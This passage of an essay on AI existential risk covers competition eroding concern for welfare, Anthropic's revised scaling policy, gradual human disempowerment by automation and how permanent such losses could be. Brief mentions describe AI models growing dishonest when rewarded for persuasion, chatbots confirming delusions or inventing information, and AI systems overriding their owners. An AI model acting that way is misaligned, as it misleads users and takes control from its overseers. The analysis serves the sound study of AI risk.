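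Alexander then asks why human life hasn't already become this bleak, and he finds several restraints. We have more than we need to survive, so we can waste some of it. Cruelty eventually reduces profit, since a starved slave does less work. People can agree on rules and enforce them. Competitors also often have to serve other people to succeed. The owner of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American coffee drinkers and attract Ethiopian workers, even without caring about either group.

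Alexander thinks technology could weaken all of these restraints. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons its customers without their knowledge, its sales will no longer reflect what is good for them. A robot that picks coffee would remove the need to attract workers. He hopes a superintelligent AI with human values will take charge before competition forces out concern for welfare, so his solution requires solving the alignment problem from the takeover argument.

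Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that assuming people are only 95% selfish would be enough to change his conclusion. This reply works if unselfishness changes who wins, so it applies better to people than to rats. A rat that shares its food still leaves fewer descendants. But people can use their small amount of unselfishness to boycott a cheat or vote for a law, and customers who paid slightly more for the generous firms' products could close a gap of one percentage point.

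### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Companies competing for customers do not make a future evolutionary if somebody set up that competition on purpose and could end it.

The main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided to make it.

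Farming also shows that an evolutionary future need not be bad. The descendants of those farmers built hospitals and wrote novels, and most people today would not choose to go back. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be, but it would be surprising if competitive success and moral worth always went together. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently leaves the future far worse than it could have been. Such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. By the expected-value definition, whether it counts would depend on how much of the loss people should have expected anyway.

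Competition could shape the distant future even if it eventually ended. Digital minds that did well because they enjoyed work more, or feared failure more, might become the majority. Once competition ended, they could choose the future freely, but they would choose it according to the values that competition had selected for.

### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

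A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices, as Parliament did for the potteries. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but human societies have grown from small bands into cities, empires and a connected world economy, and that trend might continue. Existing global bodies are weak. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refuse to help a country with civilian nuclear power, but it can't force that country to give up a weapons programme.

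Conquest is another route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. Even a 95% share might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it aims at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

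A world government would not automatically escape the problem either. Its officials would compete for promotion, and its ruler would have to keep the generals loyal. If it became a tyranny, there would be no freer country for its subjects to flee to or learn from. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. A world government could therefore replace one existential catastrophe with another.

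Coordination is less dangerous and has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have also agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although affordable substitutes made that agreement easier.

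Such agreements fail for two main reasons even when everyone is rational. The parties may have different information, because a country often can't prove how strong its defences are without showing an enemy how to defeat them. They may also be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. Nothing stops the stronger country from using its new resources to demand more the next year.

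Technology might help with both problems. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But they would have to trust the machines. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly passed fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material could count as a warhead.

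A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a group that nobody can conquer can ignore its rivals. The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands until outsiders had ships that could reach them. Some futurists think the distances of outer space might protect whole civilisations.

Defence protects a company much less than it protects a state, because a company's rivals can take its customers with a cheaper product instead of seizing territory. A state with secure borders could use tariffs to shelter its generous firms from foreign competitors, but those firms would still compete with one another. Coordination or government looks like the only realistic way to keep competition between businesses from forcing out concern for welfare.

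Assadi also uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is unavoidable when all three conditions are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a minimum of 12.5%, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI first. To get below 1%, they would need to be nearly 80% confident in each condition. This is a reasonable argument against dismissing the possibility, but it doesn't set a minimum probability of catastrophe, because an unchosen future might turn out well. It also assumes that nothing else could stop the process, but competition might, for example, be too weak.

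### Slight damage from a great many actors

Competition can do terrible harm even if no group outgrows another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. One danger he describes, "Type-2b", is a technology that gives a great many actors a reason to do something slightly damaging that is devastating in total. His example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet far more than they do in ours. Drivers and power stations would together wreck that world's climate, even though no single one would make a noticeable difference.

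If a million firms can each gain £100 by doing something that causes £1,000 of damage, spread evenly over all of them, a firm that does it bears only a tenth of a penny of the damage it causes. If every firm does it, each gains £100 and loses £1,000. Every manager could understand this and still go ahead, because a firm that held back would give up nearly £100 and still bear almost £1,000 of damage from the others.

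A rule against this kind of harm can be useful even if some firms break it. If 99% of firms comply, 99% of the damage goes away, whereas one successful maker of a deadly virus might be enough for a disaster. Competition makes violations more serious, because firms that break the rule grow faster and come to cause a larger share of the harm.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall in global output of at least half that lasts more than ten years. Humanity could recover from either, so this vulnerability is by itself an existential risk factor. Devastation would be an existential catastrophe only if the damage were far worse or people could not repair it.

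### Does concern for welfare have to lose?

The selection argument applies only to welfare spending that doesn't pay for itself. In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to five dollars a day. So many workers had quit the year before that he had hired several times as many people as he employed, and the raise greatly reduced turnover. Competition spreads welfare spending that benefits the firm in this way. Much of the long improvement in living standards came from firms that did well by making things people wanted.

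The reply is that competition rewards whatever wins customers, which is usually but not always good for them. When El and Zou rewarded AI models for winning over simulated shoppers and voters, most kinds of dishonesty became slightly more common. Ford also needed his workers, and if he could have built cars without them, he would have had no business reason to pay them.

A subtler objection is that an institution that cares about welfare can still compete at full strength if it postpones spending on welfare. If the generous firms invested everything for 500 years, they would grow at 5% like their rivals, keep half of the economy and then have an enormous amount to spend. Assadi credits the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano with early versions of this argument, and cites Brian Tomasik as a sceptic. For an owner who plans over centuries, the delay is a small sacrifice compared with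 everything that comes afterwards.

The people who live during those 500 years would lose a great deal. The firm's managers would also have to remember why it was saving. Throughout, the firm would behave exactly like a hyper-optimiser, promoting managers who were good at growth, and by the end perhaps nobody in charge would want to spend the money on anything but growth.

Joe Carlsmith, who set out the takeover argument as a chain of premises, examines the objection in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He uses Christiano's term "strategy-stealing" for the idea that someone with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does and differ only in how they use what they gain. Carlsmith thinks this may well fail, because a good actor may refuse to lie, may have to protect fragile human bodies, or may stop to think while others act. His extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants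 only to grow and consume. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for anything would do.

Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off from competition with "locusts", agents that want only to expand, and thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two clearly enough. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make a deal, and he is optimistic that better technology will help. A locust has nothing to gain from a deal to slow down. Somebody would have to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful, and he finds the amount of control this might require frightening.

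Carlsmith admits that choosing the locust as the competitor is slightly unfair, since it has exactly the values that make coordination impossible. Such agents may never exist. He also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily lack conscious beings. Locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, their society would not be uninhabited in Bostrom's sense, though they might still be miserable.

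The best-supported objection is that selection may be too slow to matter. Assadi accepts that selection looks weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. In the growth example, the generous firms still hold more than a quarter of the economy after a century of disadvantage, and a government could change the rules many times in that period.

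Assadi gives two reasons to think this may be temporary. First, people today can make inefficient choices because they live far above subsistence, but income per person can't grow forever. Second, technology changes so quickly that no practice remains the best long enough to take over. If progress slowed, selection would have time to work. AI could strengthen or weaken this selection. It would let successful firms expand and copy themselves much faster, but it might also keep changing which firms are successful. The selection argument is therefore much stronger for the distant future than for the next few decades, unless institutions abandon concern for welfare before competition forces them to.

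### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic may be an example of competition forcing out concern for welfare. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready, whatever its competitors were doing. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that a single company might be unable to meet some of the strictest safeguards, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular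 public reports on risk.

This is close to what the Staffordshire potters said in 1863. It is evidence that the leaders of a company founded to make AI safer felt enough competitive pressure to give up a safety commitment, but weaker evidence that the pressure was as great as they thought. No rival had driven Anthropic out of business for pausing, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept the commitment and later had to act on it.

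A critic could answer that by dropping the commitment, the company adds to the pressure it complains of. Both could be right, because each company can truthfully cite its rivals as a reason to continue while giving them the same reason. But the argument that a lone pause would achieve nothing depends on assumptions about rivals. A leading developer that stopped might lose its position, or it might persuade a government to act or give a nervous competitor an excuse to slow down.

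A company that means what it says about competition should welcome a rule that binds everyone, as the potters did, and Anthropic's stated support for coordinated pacing is consistent with this. There are few enough leading developers for something like the Alanya system, but violations would be harder to detect, because training runs happen inside data centres, whereas fishers can see a boat in the wrong place. The potters also had one parliament that could legislate for all 26 firms and most of their competitors, while the leading AI developers are divided mainly between the United States and China, so no single legislature can bind them all.

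## What happens when economies and states no longer need people?

As long as a firm needs workers and customers, it has to offer wages people will accept and products they will buy, however little its owners care about them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. People would then lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever schemed against anyone. In their view, this loss could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

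The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours breaks their argument into six claims:

1. Large institutions such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they rely on human work and thinking.
3. Institutions that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. AI may take over important roles partly because it pursues an institution's targets more ruthlessly than people do, which makes any bad targets more harmful.
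5. When one institution stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could gradually lose power, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Voting and shopping are forms of explicit control, which people use deliberately to influence states and economies. People also have influence that nobody intended, because states and economies depend on them. This dependence strengthens explicit control, since most people's spending money comes from wages, and governments are more responsive to voters who could also go on strike.

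### Does being needed protect people?

Some cases fit the second claim poorly. American cotton planters depended completely on enslaved workers but treated them with great cruelty. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in Qatar but have almost no political influence, because an employer can easily replace any one of them. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate and are hard to replace.

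Votes can protect a group whose labour nobody needs, as they do for pensioners. Rich countries spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners live among workers who pay the taxes and have ageing parents, and no country has ever had a population made up almost entirely of people whose labour isn't needed.

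It is also hard to tell how much votes achieve on their own. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed changes in American policy with opinion surveys. They found that, after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on what the government did. If that is right, governments may serve ordinary people more because they need them than because of elections. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so it is hard to tell whose opinion mattered.

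These cases support only a narrower version of the claim. People usually get more when their refusing to cooperate would hurt someone powerful, and AI would make many such refusals harmless to the powerful.

### How people lose influence over an economy

Household spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the US economy. Firms therefore mostly produce what households want, and households mostly pay with money they earned by working. If AI did the work, a growing share of spending would come from the owners of AI, governments, and automated firms buying from one another. More of the economy would produce chips, power stations and weapons, and less would produce things for ordinary people.

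This can happen without anyone wanting it. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm adopts an AI trading system and beats its human rivals, who then have to adopt one too. The early adopters rightly feel more powerful. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was much better. The directors still have the legal right to decide, but using it has become too expensive. This step extends the loss of influence to owners; without it, the scenario would describe a few people gaining power over everyone else.

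Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, but their living standards may still rise every year. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, even though the economy is richer than ever.

Because land is scarce, people whose incomes grow more slowly than the economy could become poorer in absolute terms. Suppose a family earns £40,000 a year and spends £4,000 of it on rent for the land under its home. The economy then grows a hundredfold, while the family's income only doubles to £80,000. If land rents rise in step with the economy, the same plot will cost £400,000 a year, five times the family's income. The land that grows its food will also be more expensive. A law reserving some land for housing and farming would easily solve this, provided that people still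 had enough influence to pass it.

### Would full automation destroy wages?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as AI advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work consists of tiny tasks of varying complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity limit that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for another. Early automation therefore raises wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. After a certain point, there are too many workers for the tasks that are left, and a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same job.

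Investment counteracts automation's downward pressure on wages, because a larger stock of machines makes human work scarce relative to machines again. Four simulations show that wages depend on whether automation or investment is faster.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, as output grows by about 2% a year |
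| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, wages that collapse permanently end up at about 36% of their starting level, even though output in the baseline AGI scenario eventually grows by 18% a year. When they add a scarce resource, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

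Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a conclusion that sounds much happier. In this model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Computing power is costly, so wages stay above zero. But labour's share of income can't exceed

H ÷ (Q + H)

where *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and *Q* is the computing power of all machines. If *Q* grows to 99 times *H*, workers receive at most 1% of income, and their share keeps falling towards zero as machines multiply.

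Yet Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. In the proof, a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI, produce things in the old way and earn the old wage. In a competitive market, they must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone. Otherwise, moving them there would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have done so.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh start from one with plenty of machinery, which makes labour scarce and valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what people would earn if they had no machines. So both models suggest that workers will do no worse than people without machines, but that could still leave them earning far less than a modern wage.

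Restrepo's proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are also scarce, a zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents combined would still rise because people own the land. But the rents would go to landowners, not to renters like the family in the earlier example.

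Restrepo's title refers to a different kind of loss, that of no longer being needed. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, hardly anything would change. Workers there could be better paid than ever and still have nothing to gain from a strike.

### Work that machines might never take

Several economists doubt that labour's share of income has to vanish. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that it stays positive if machines can never do some essential physical task. If physical work has a weight of 20% in production, workers keep 20% of income indefinitely. The mathematics is sound, but it rests on a strong assumption that robots will never be able to do that task.

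*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will remain necessary to verify what AI agents produce. Without enough checking, the economy would fill up with work that looks useful but isn't. The need for verification would preserve human influence only if firms paid people to check the work carefully. Firms may prefer to use a second AI system, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they had too many records to read.

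People may want some things because a person made them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality, gives an example in which machine-made goods can add up to 10 points to a person's happiness and human-made ones, such as concerts, at most 1. With one unit of each per person, labour receives about 9% of all spending. With five units of machine-made goods per person it receives 52%, and with ten units 99%, because people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want and spend their money on concerts instead.

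The essay nevertheless predicts that labour's share will fall towards zero. Beaches and minerals will stay scarce too, and some spending has no natural limit, such as spending on an arms race or by a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy digital minds as possible. A concert also takes up an evening that the audience could have spent on far better machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US output today, and even if that share grew enormously, a few stars might earn most of the money.

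If machines can do everything, labour's share of income probably becomes very small. Whether ordinary people become poorer is much less certain, because it depends on land, the speed of automation and what governments do.

### Could people live on capital or transfers?

Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that a small share of the growing output would be enough to compensate workers. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers lose income worth about 42% of the original output. But once output has grown tenfold, which takes about 14 years at 18% a year, about 4% of it would cover the whole loss. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

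Ensuring that somebody keeps deciding to pay is therefore harder than finding the money. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still receive a dividend and can vote out politicians who reduce it, but they have no equivalent of a worker's power to withhold labour.

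Owning capital is safer than relying on government payments, because a shareholder doesn't need a new political decision every year. Many people own no capital now, so it would help most if they acquired shares before their wages fell. But a share is a legal claim, worth something only while courts and police enforce it. A government that didn't need small shareholders could tax them heavily or let large shareholders dilute their holdings.

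Both proposals could prevent poverty, which counters the claim that automation must make people destitute. But they would work only for as long as the state protects the people who benefit, so they do little to answer the claim that automation makes people dependent.

### States without taxpayers or soldiers

Governments have needed ordinary people's money, service and obedience. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and the elected government fled. Workers began a general strike and senior civil servants refused to carry out orders. The new rulers gave up after four days without being defeated in battle. In Britain, one of the main arguments for giving nearly all men the vote in 1918 was that many who had fought in the war could not vote.

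A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies, policed its streets with machines and ran its ministries on software would need much less cooperation from its people. In 1920, German civil servants went on strike against the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup in Berlin. An AI civil service that obeyed whoever controlled it would have kept working for the coup's leaders.

States funded by oil give some idea of how governments behave when they don't depend on taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings and asserts that most people there live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Venezuela is poor, but the World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries. Saudi citizens receive free schooling and health care but lack political power. They are closer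 to the comfortable but powerless people whom philosophers of existential risk worry about than to the destitute.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them less democratic. Countries with oil may have been autocratic for other reasons, such as a history of weak institutions.

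The Saudi king responded to the Arab uprisings of 2011 by announcing about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. His government apparently still feared its citizens, even though it didn't need their taxes. Oil states also rely on human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot. An automated state would have less reason to buy loyalty, so judging by oil states may lead us to underestimate the danger.

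Norway shows that voters can keep control of a rich state. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund now worth well over a trillion dollars. But the state has always depended on its people, whose ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending.

Keeping their legal power may not be enough for voters, because formal authority can persist while effective influence disappears, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. Ministers may not understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. Voters also depend on officials to carry out election results, which today takes many thousands of people, any of whom can refuse an illegal order. AI officials could do this better than human ones if their makers trained them to obey the law above any particular leader, but much worse if one person could instruct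 them all.

The outcome probably depends a great deal on a country's existing institutions. A country with honest elections and independent courts could write citizens' rights into its automated state while the government still needed their consent. According to the Swedish research institute V-Dem, more than two-thirds of the world's people live under autocracies. They might lose the bargaining power that has often brought democracy in the past.

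### Culture, and how the losses spread

Culture is the least obvious of the three, because nobody runs it. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. This limits how harmful they can become, since a custom that ruins its followers eventually dies out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex even within marriage, had several thousand American members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now.

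AI weakens this limit because it can write songs, argue about politics and keep people company, and other AI systems can read and repeat what it produces. A harmful idea could then keep spreading even after harming its human followers. People also choose what to read and watch, but a media company could use AI to make its products so addictive that those choices are poor evidence of what people would want on reflection. 80,000 Hours worries that such entertainment could develop into a technology for political persuasion.

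When people lose influence in one area, they then find it harder to keep it in the others. An automated industry has money to lobby and pays a growing share of taxes, so a government hesitates to regulate it. Weak regulation lets the industry replace more workers, who then have less money to support campaigns and newspapers. Meanwhile, people who get their news and companionship from AI may come to see the change as natural or blame one another for it.

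Corrections can also spread through the same connections. In the nineteenth century, British campaigners used newspapers and novels to make child labour scandalous, and Parliament then restrained the factories. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds up the loss and leave out the resistance it would provoke. A decline could spread through a society by these connections, but it is unclear whether it would spread faster than people could respond.

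### Would loyal AI representatives be enough?

Perhaps everyone could have an AI system that defended their interests. It would read every contract, track every bill in parliament and negotiate with companies as skilfully as the companies' own software. Most people have never had a good lawyer, so having this help at any hour for almost nothing could make them considerably more powerful than they are now.

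In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to lose power even if developers align each AI system with its user. People would voluntarily give AI more and more authority, because those who didn't would fall behind. Loyal AI advisers might speed this up. If a shopkeeper's rivals are all replacing their staff with AI, an honest adviser would recommend doing the same, although shopkeepers as a group might prefer that nobody did. The shopkeepers' AI systems could propose an agreement to keep human staff, and might be much better than people at negotiating it, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

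Unequal resources are a further problem. Forethought distinguishes contests in which extra spending soon stops helping from contests that the biggest spender wins. A lawsuit may be the first sort. Once both sides have excellent lawyers, the outcome depends on the evidence, so a poor client with a loyal AI could do well against a rich company. A war may be the second sort, because a side with overwhelming force wins regardless of luck. Loyal AI representatives might be enough if politics resembles a lawsuit, but if it resembles a war, or an advertising campaign in which the most heavily promoted message wins, richer opponents will overpower them.

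This objection is stronger than the ones about money because it involves giving people a way to act as well as an income. It works best early, while people still have votes and property that their representatives can use.

### How much do institutions still need people in 2026?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The survey gives the same weight to a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot as to a bank that has automated its accounts, and a firm that uses AI may still be far from able to do without staff.

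The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whether AI could replace people. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

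That is a very large rise in about a year, but the projects are limited to those a freelancer can finish alone at a computer. They leave out physical work, teamwork and long conversations with clients whose requirements change. The index also measures what AI can do, not what people have let it do. Together the two measures suggest that AI's ability to replace people is growing much faster than institutions' independence from people. A more direct test of that independence would be how much a firm's output fell if its staff walked out for a month. At nearly all firms today, it would surely fall a lot.

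In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations. Two of the four authors also helped write the argument about gradual disempowerment. The team used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They counted a person as disempowered if that person came to hold false beliefs, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the person later did.

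Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages that the AI had written word for word and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

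In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Of the study's findings, this is the most relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because customer choice is supposed to keep companies serving people, but here customers seem to reward some of what might harm them. The share of such conversations in the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the reason may be that different people started to leave ratings.

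The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a person could easily rate a "severe" case as moderate. The study covers only one company's customers, and someone who regretted taking advice may never have returned to say so.

More importantly, it doesn't measure the loss of influence over institutions, so a hermit with accurate beliefs and authentic values would count as fully empowered. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, but suggest the two are connected. Teams of people and AI may displace people working alone before AI displaces the teams. If the people on those teams mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans still have the jobs.

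### From lost influence to catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to restore it. Even permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's potential value, and whether it would do so is the most contested part of the argument.

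The most direct route to existential catastrophe is extinction or something close to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people who can no longer command resources might become unable to sustain themselves. The family priced off its land is a small example. For this to happen to everyone, though, an immensely rich society would have to refuse its people a tiny share of its output. Indifferent institutions might do that, but just a few powerful owners or AI systems with some concern for humans could keep people alive at little cost.

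The future could also lose most of its value in the ways Bostrom described, through unconscious machines or unchecked competition among digital minds. 80,000 Hours mentions both, but acknowledges that benevolent AI systems might run a society in which people flourish, or that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to successors it admired. The likelihood of each of these outcomes is very uncertain.

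When people lose influence, they lose the ability to correct institutions, so which of these futures follows depends on what the institutions are already pursuing. If they pursue profit or military strength, and the AI systems inside them faithfully do the same, the result would be good for anyone only by luck. If the AI systems themselves gave some weight to human welfare, the institutions might serve people even without needing them, and they would no longer be hyper-optimisers.

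An AI system that cared about people might refuse to pursue a company's narrow goal. But companies have commercial reasons to prefer obedient systems, and people worried about AI takeover most want to avoid systems that override their owners, even for humanity's sake.

The argument is therefore strongest as a prediction of relative disempowerment. If AI can do nearly all work, most people will probably lose much of the influence they had because they were needed, unless they first secure other kinds of power. Mass destitution is possible, but cheap policies could prevent it. An existential catastrophe would also require that the loss of influence be irreversible and that the institutions left in charge pursue goals that leave little of value.

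## Would the damage be permanent?

If people had no influence for two centuries, they would lose only one five-thousandth of a future that could last a million years. Hyper-optimisers threaten humanity's long-term potential only if the harm they do could last for much of the future.

### A small chance of recovery each year

Suppose a society has fallen into a bad state and has a 1% chance of recovering each year. The chance that it has still not recovered after *t* years is 0.99ᵗ, which is about 37% after 100 years and under 1% after 500. The table compares this with less hopeful cases.

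| Yearly chance of recovery | Still in the bad state after 100 years | After 500 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 1% at first, then 2% lower each year than the year before | 65% | 61% | 61% |

With a constant one-in-10,000 chance of recovery each year, the society would wait 10,000 years on average. That would be terrible to live through, but it is only 1% of a million-year future. In the last row, if recovery doesn't happen within about two centuries, it almost certainly never will. If the bad state is worth nothing and recovery would restore everything, entering it destroys about 61% of the future's expected value, which passes the lower of the two thresholds that Greaves suggests. So the damage can be permanent even if the chance of recovery never reaches zero, but only if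 that chance falls towards zero fairly quickly.

Nobody knows the society's true chance of recovering each year, and averaging the possibilities can mislead. Somebody might think there is a 90% probability that the chance is 1% a year and a 10% probability that it is zero. The average is 0.9% a year. A constant 0.9% chance would make eventual recovery certain, but this person thinks there is a 10% probability that the society never recovers. If it were still in the same state after 500 years, they should be about 94% sure that it was stuck. Anyone who claims that the damage would be permanent therefore needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

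Past institutions have not been permanent. *The mortality of companies* describes earlier research showing that the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms roughly follow an exponential distribution. A constant yearly chance of failure produces this pattern, so old firms are not much safer than young ones. Empires have not lasted either. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a simulation of farming states in the Old World. About 30% of the states broke down from within, because a growing population left too many people competing for too few elite positions. Expanding neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires had few rivals that could invade them, but they all eventually broke down from within.

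When an empire falls, though, its subjects often get another ruler, so people may regain influence much less often than institutions fail. Advanced AI might also remove both things that ended the simulated empires, since a world government would have no neighbours and a state run by machines would not depend on ambitious officials.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses similar reasoning to examine whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. An improvement made today lasts only until some outside event wipes it out. Anyone who expects bad institutions to be temporary for this reason should expect the same of most good reforms.

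### Many small harms and one trigger

Society might break down too badly for the survivors to rebuild it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause such a breakdown. Under the decisive hypothesis, an artificial superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's potential beyond recovery. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

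Her argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads along the connections between the parts, and its effects may amplify one another until the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. For example, one trading program makes a small error, other programs react by selling, and their sales cause more sales. She sees similar loops in politics, where a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with even more surveillance.

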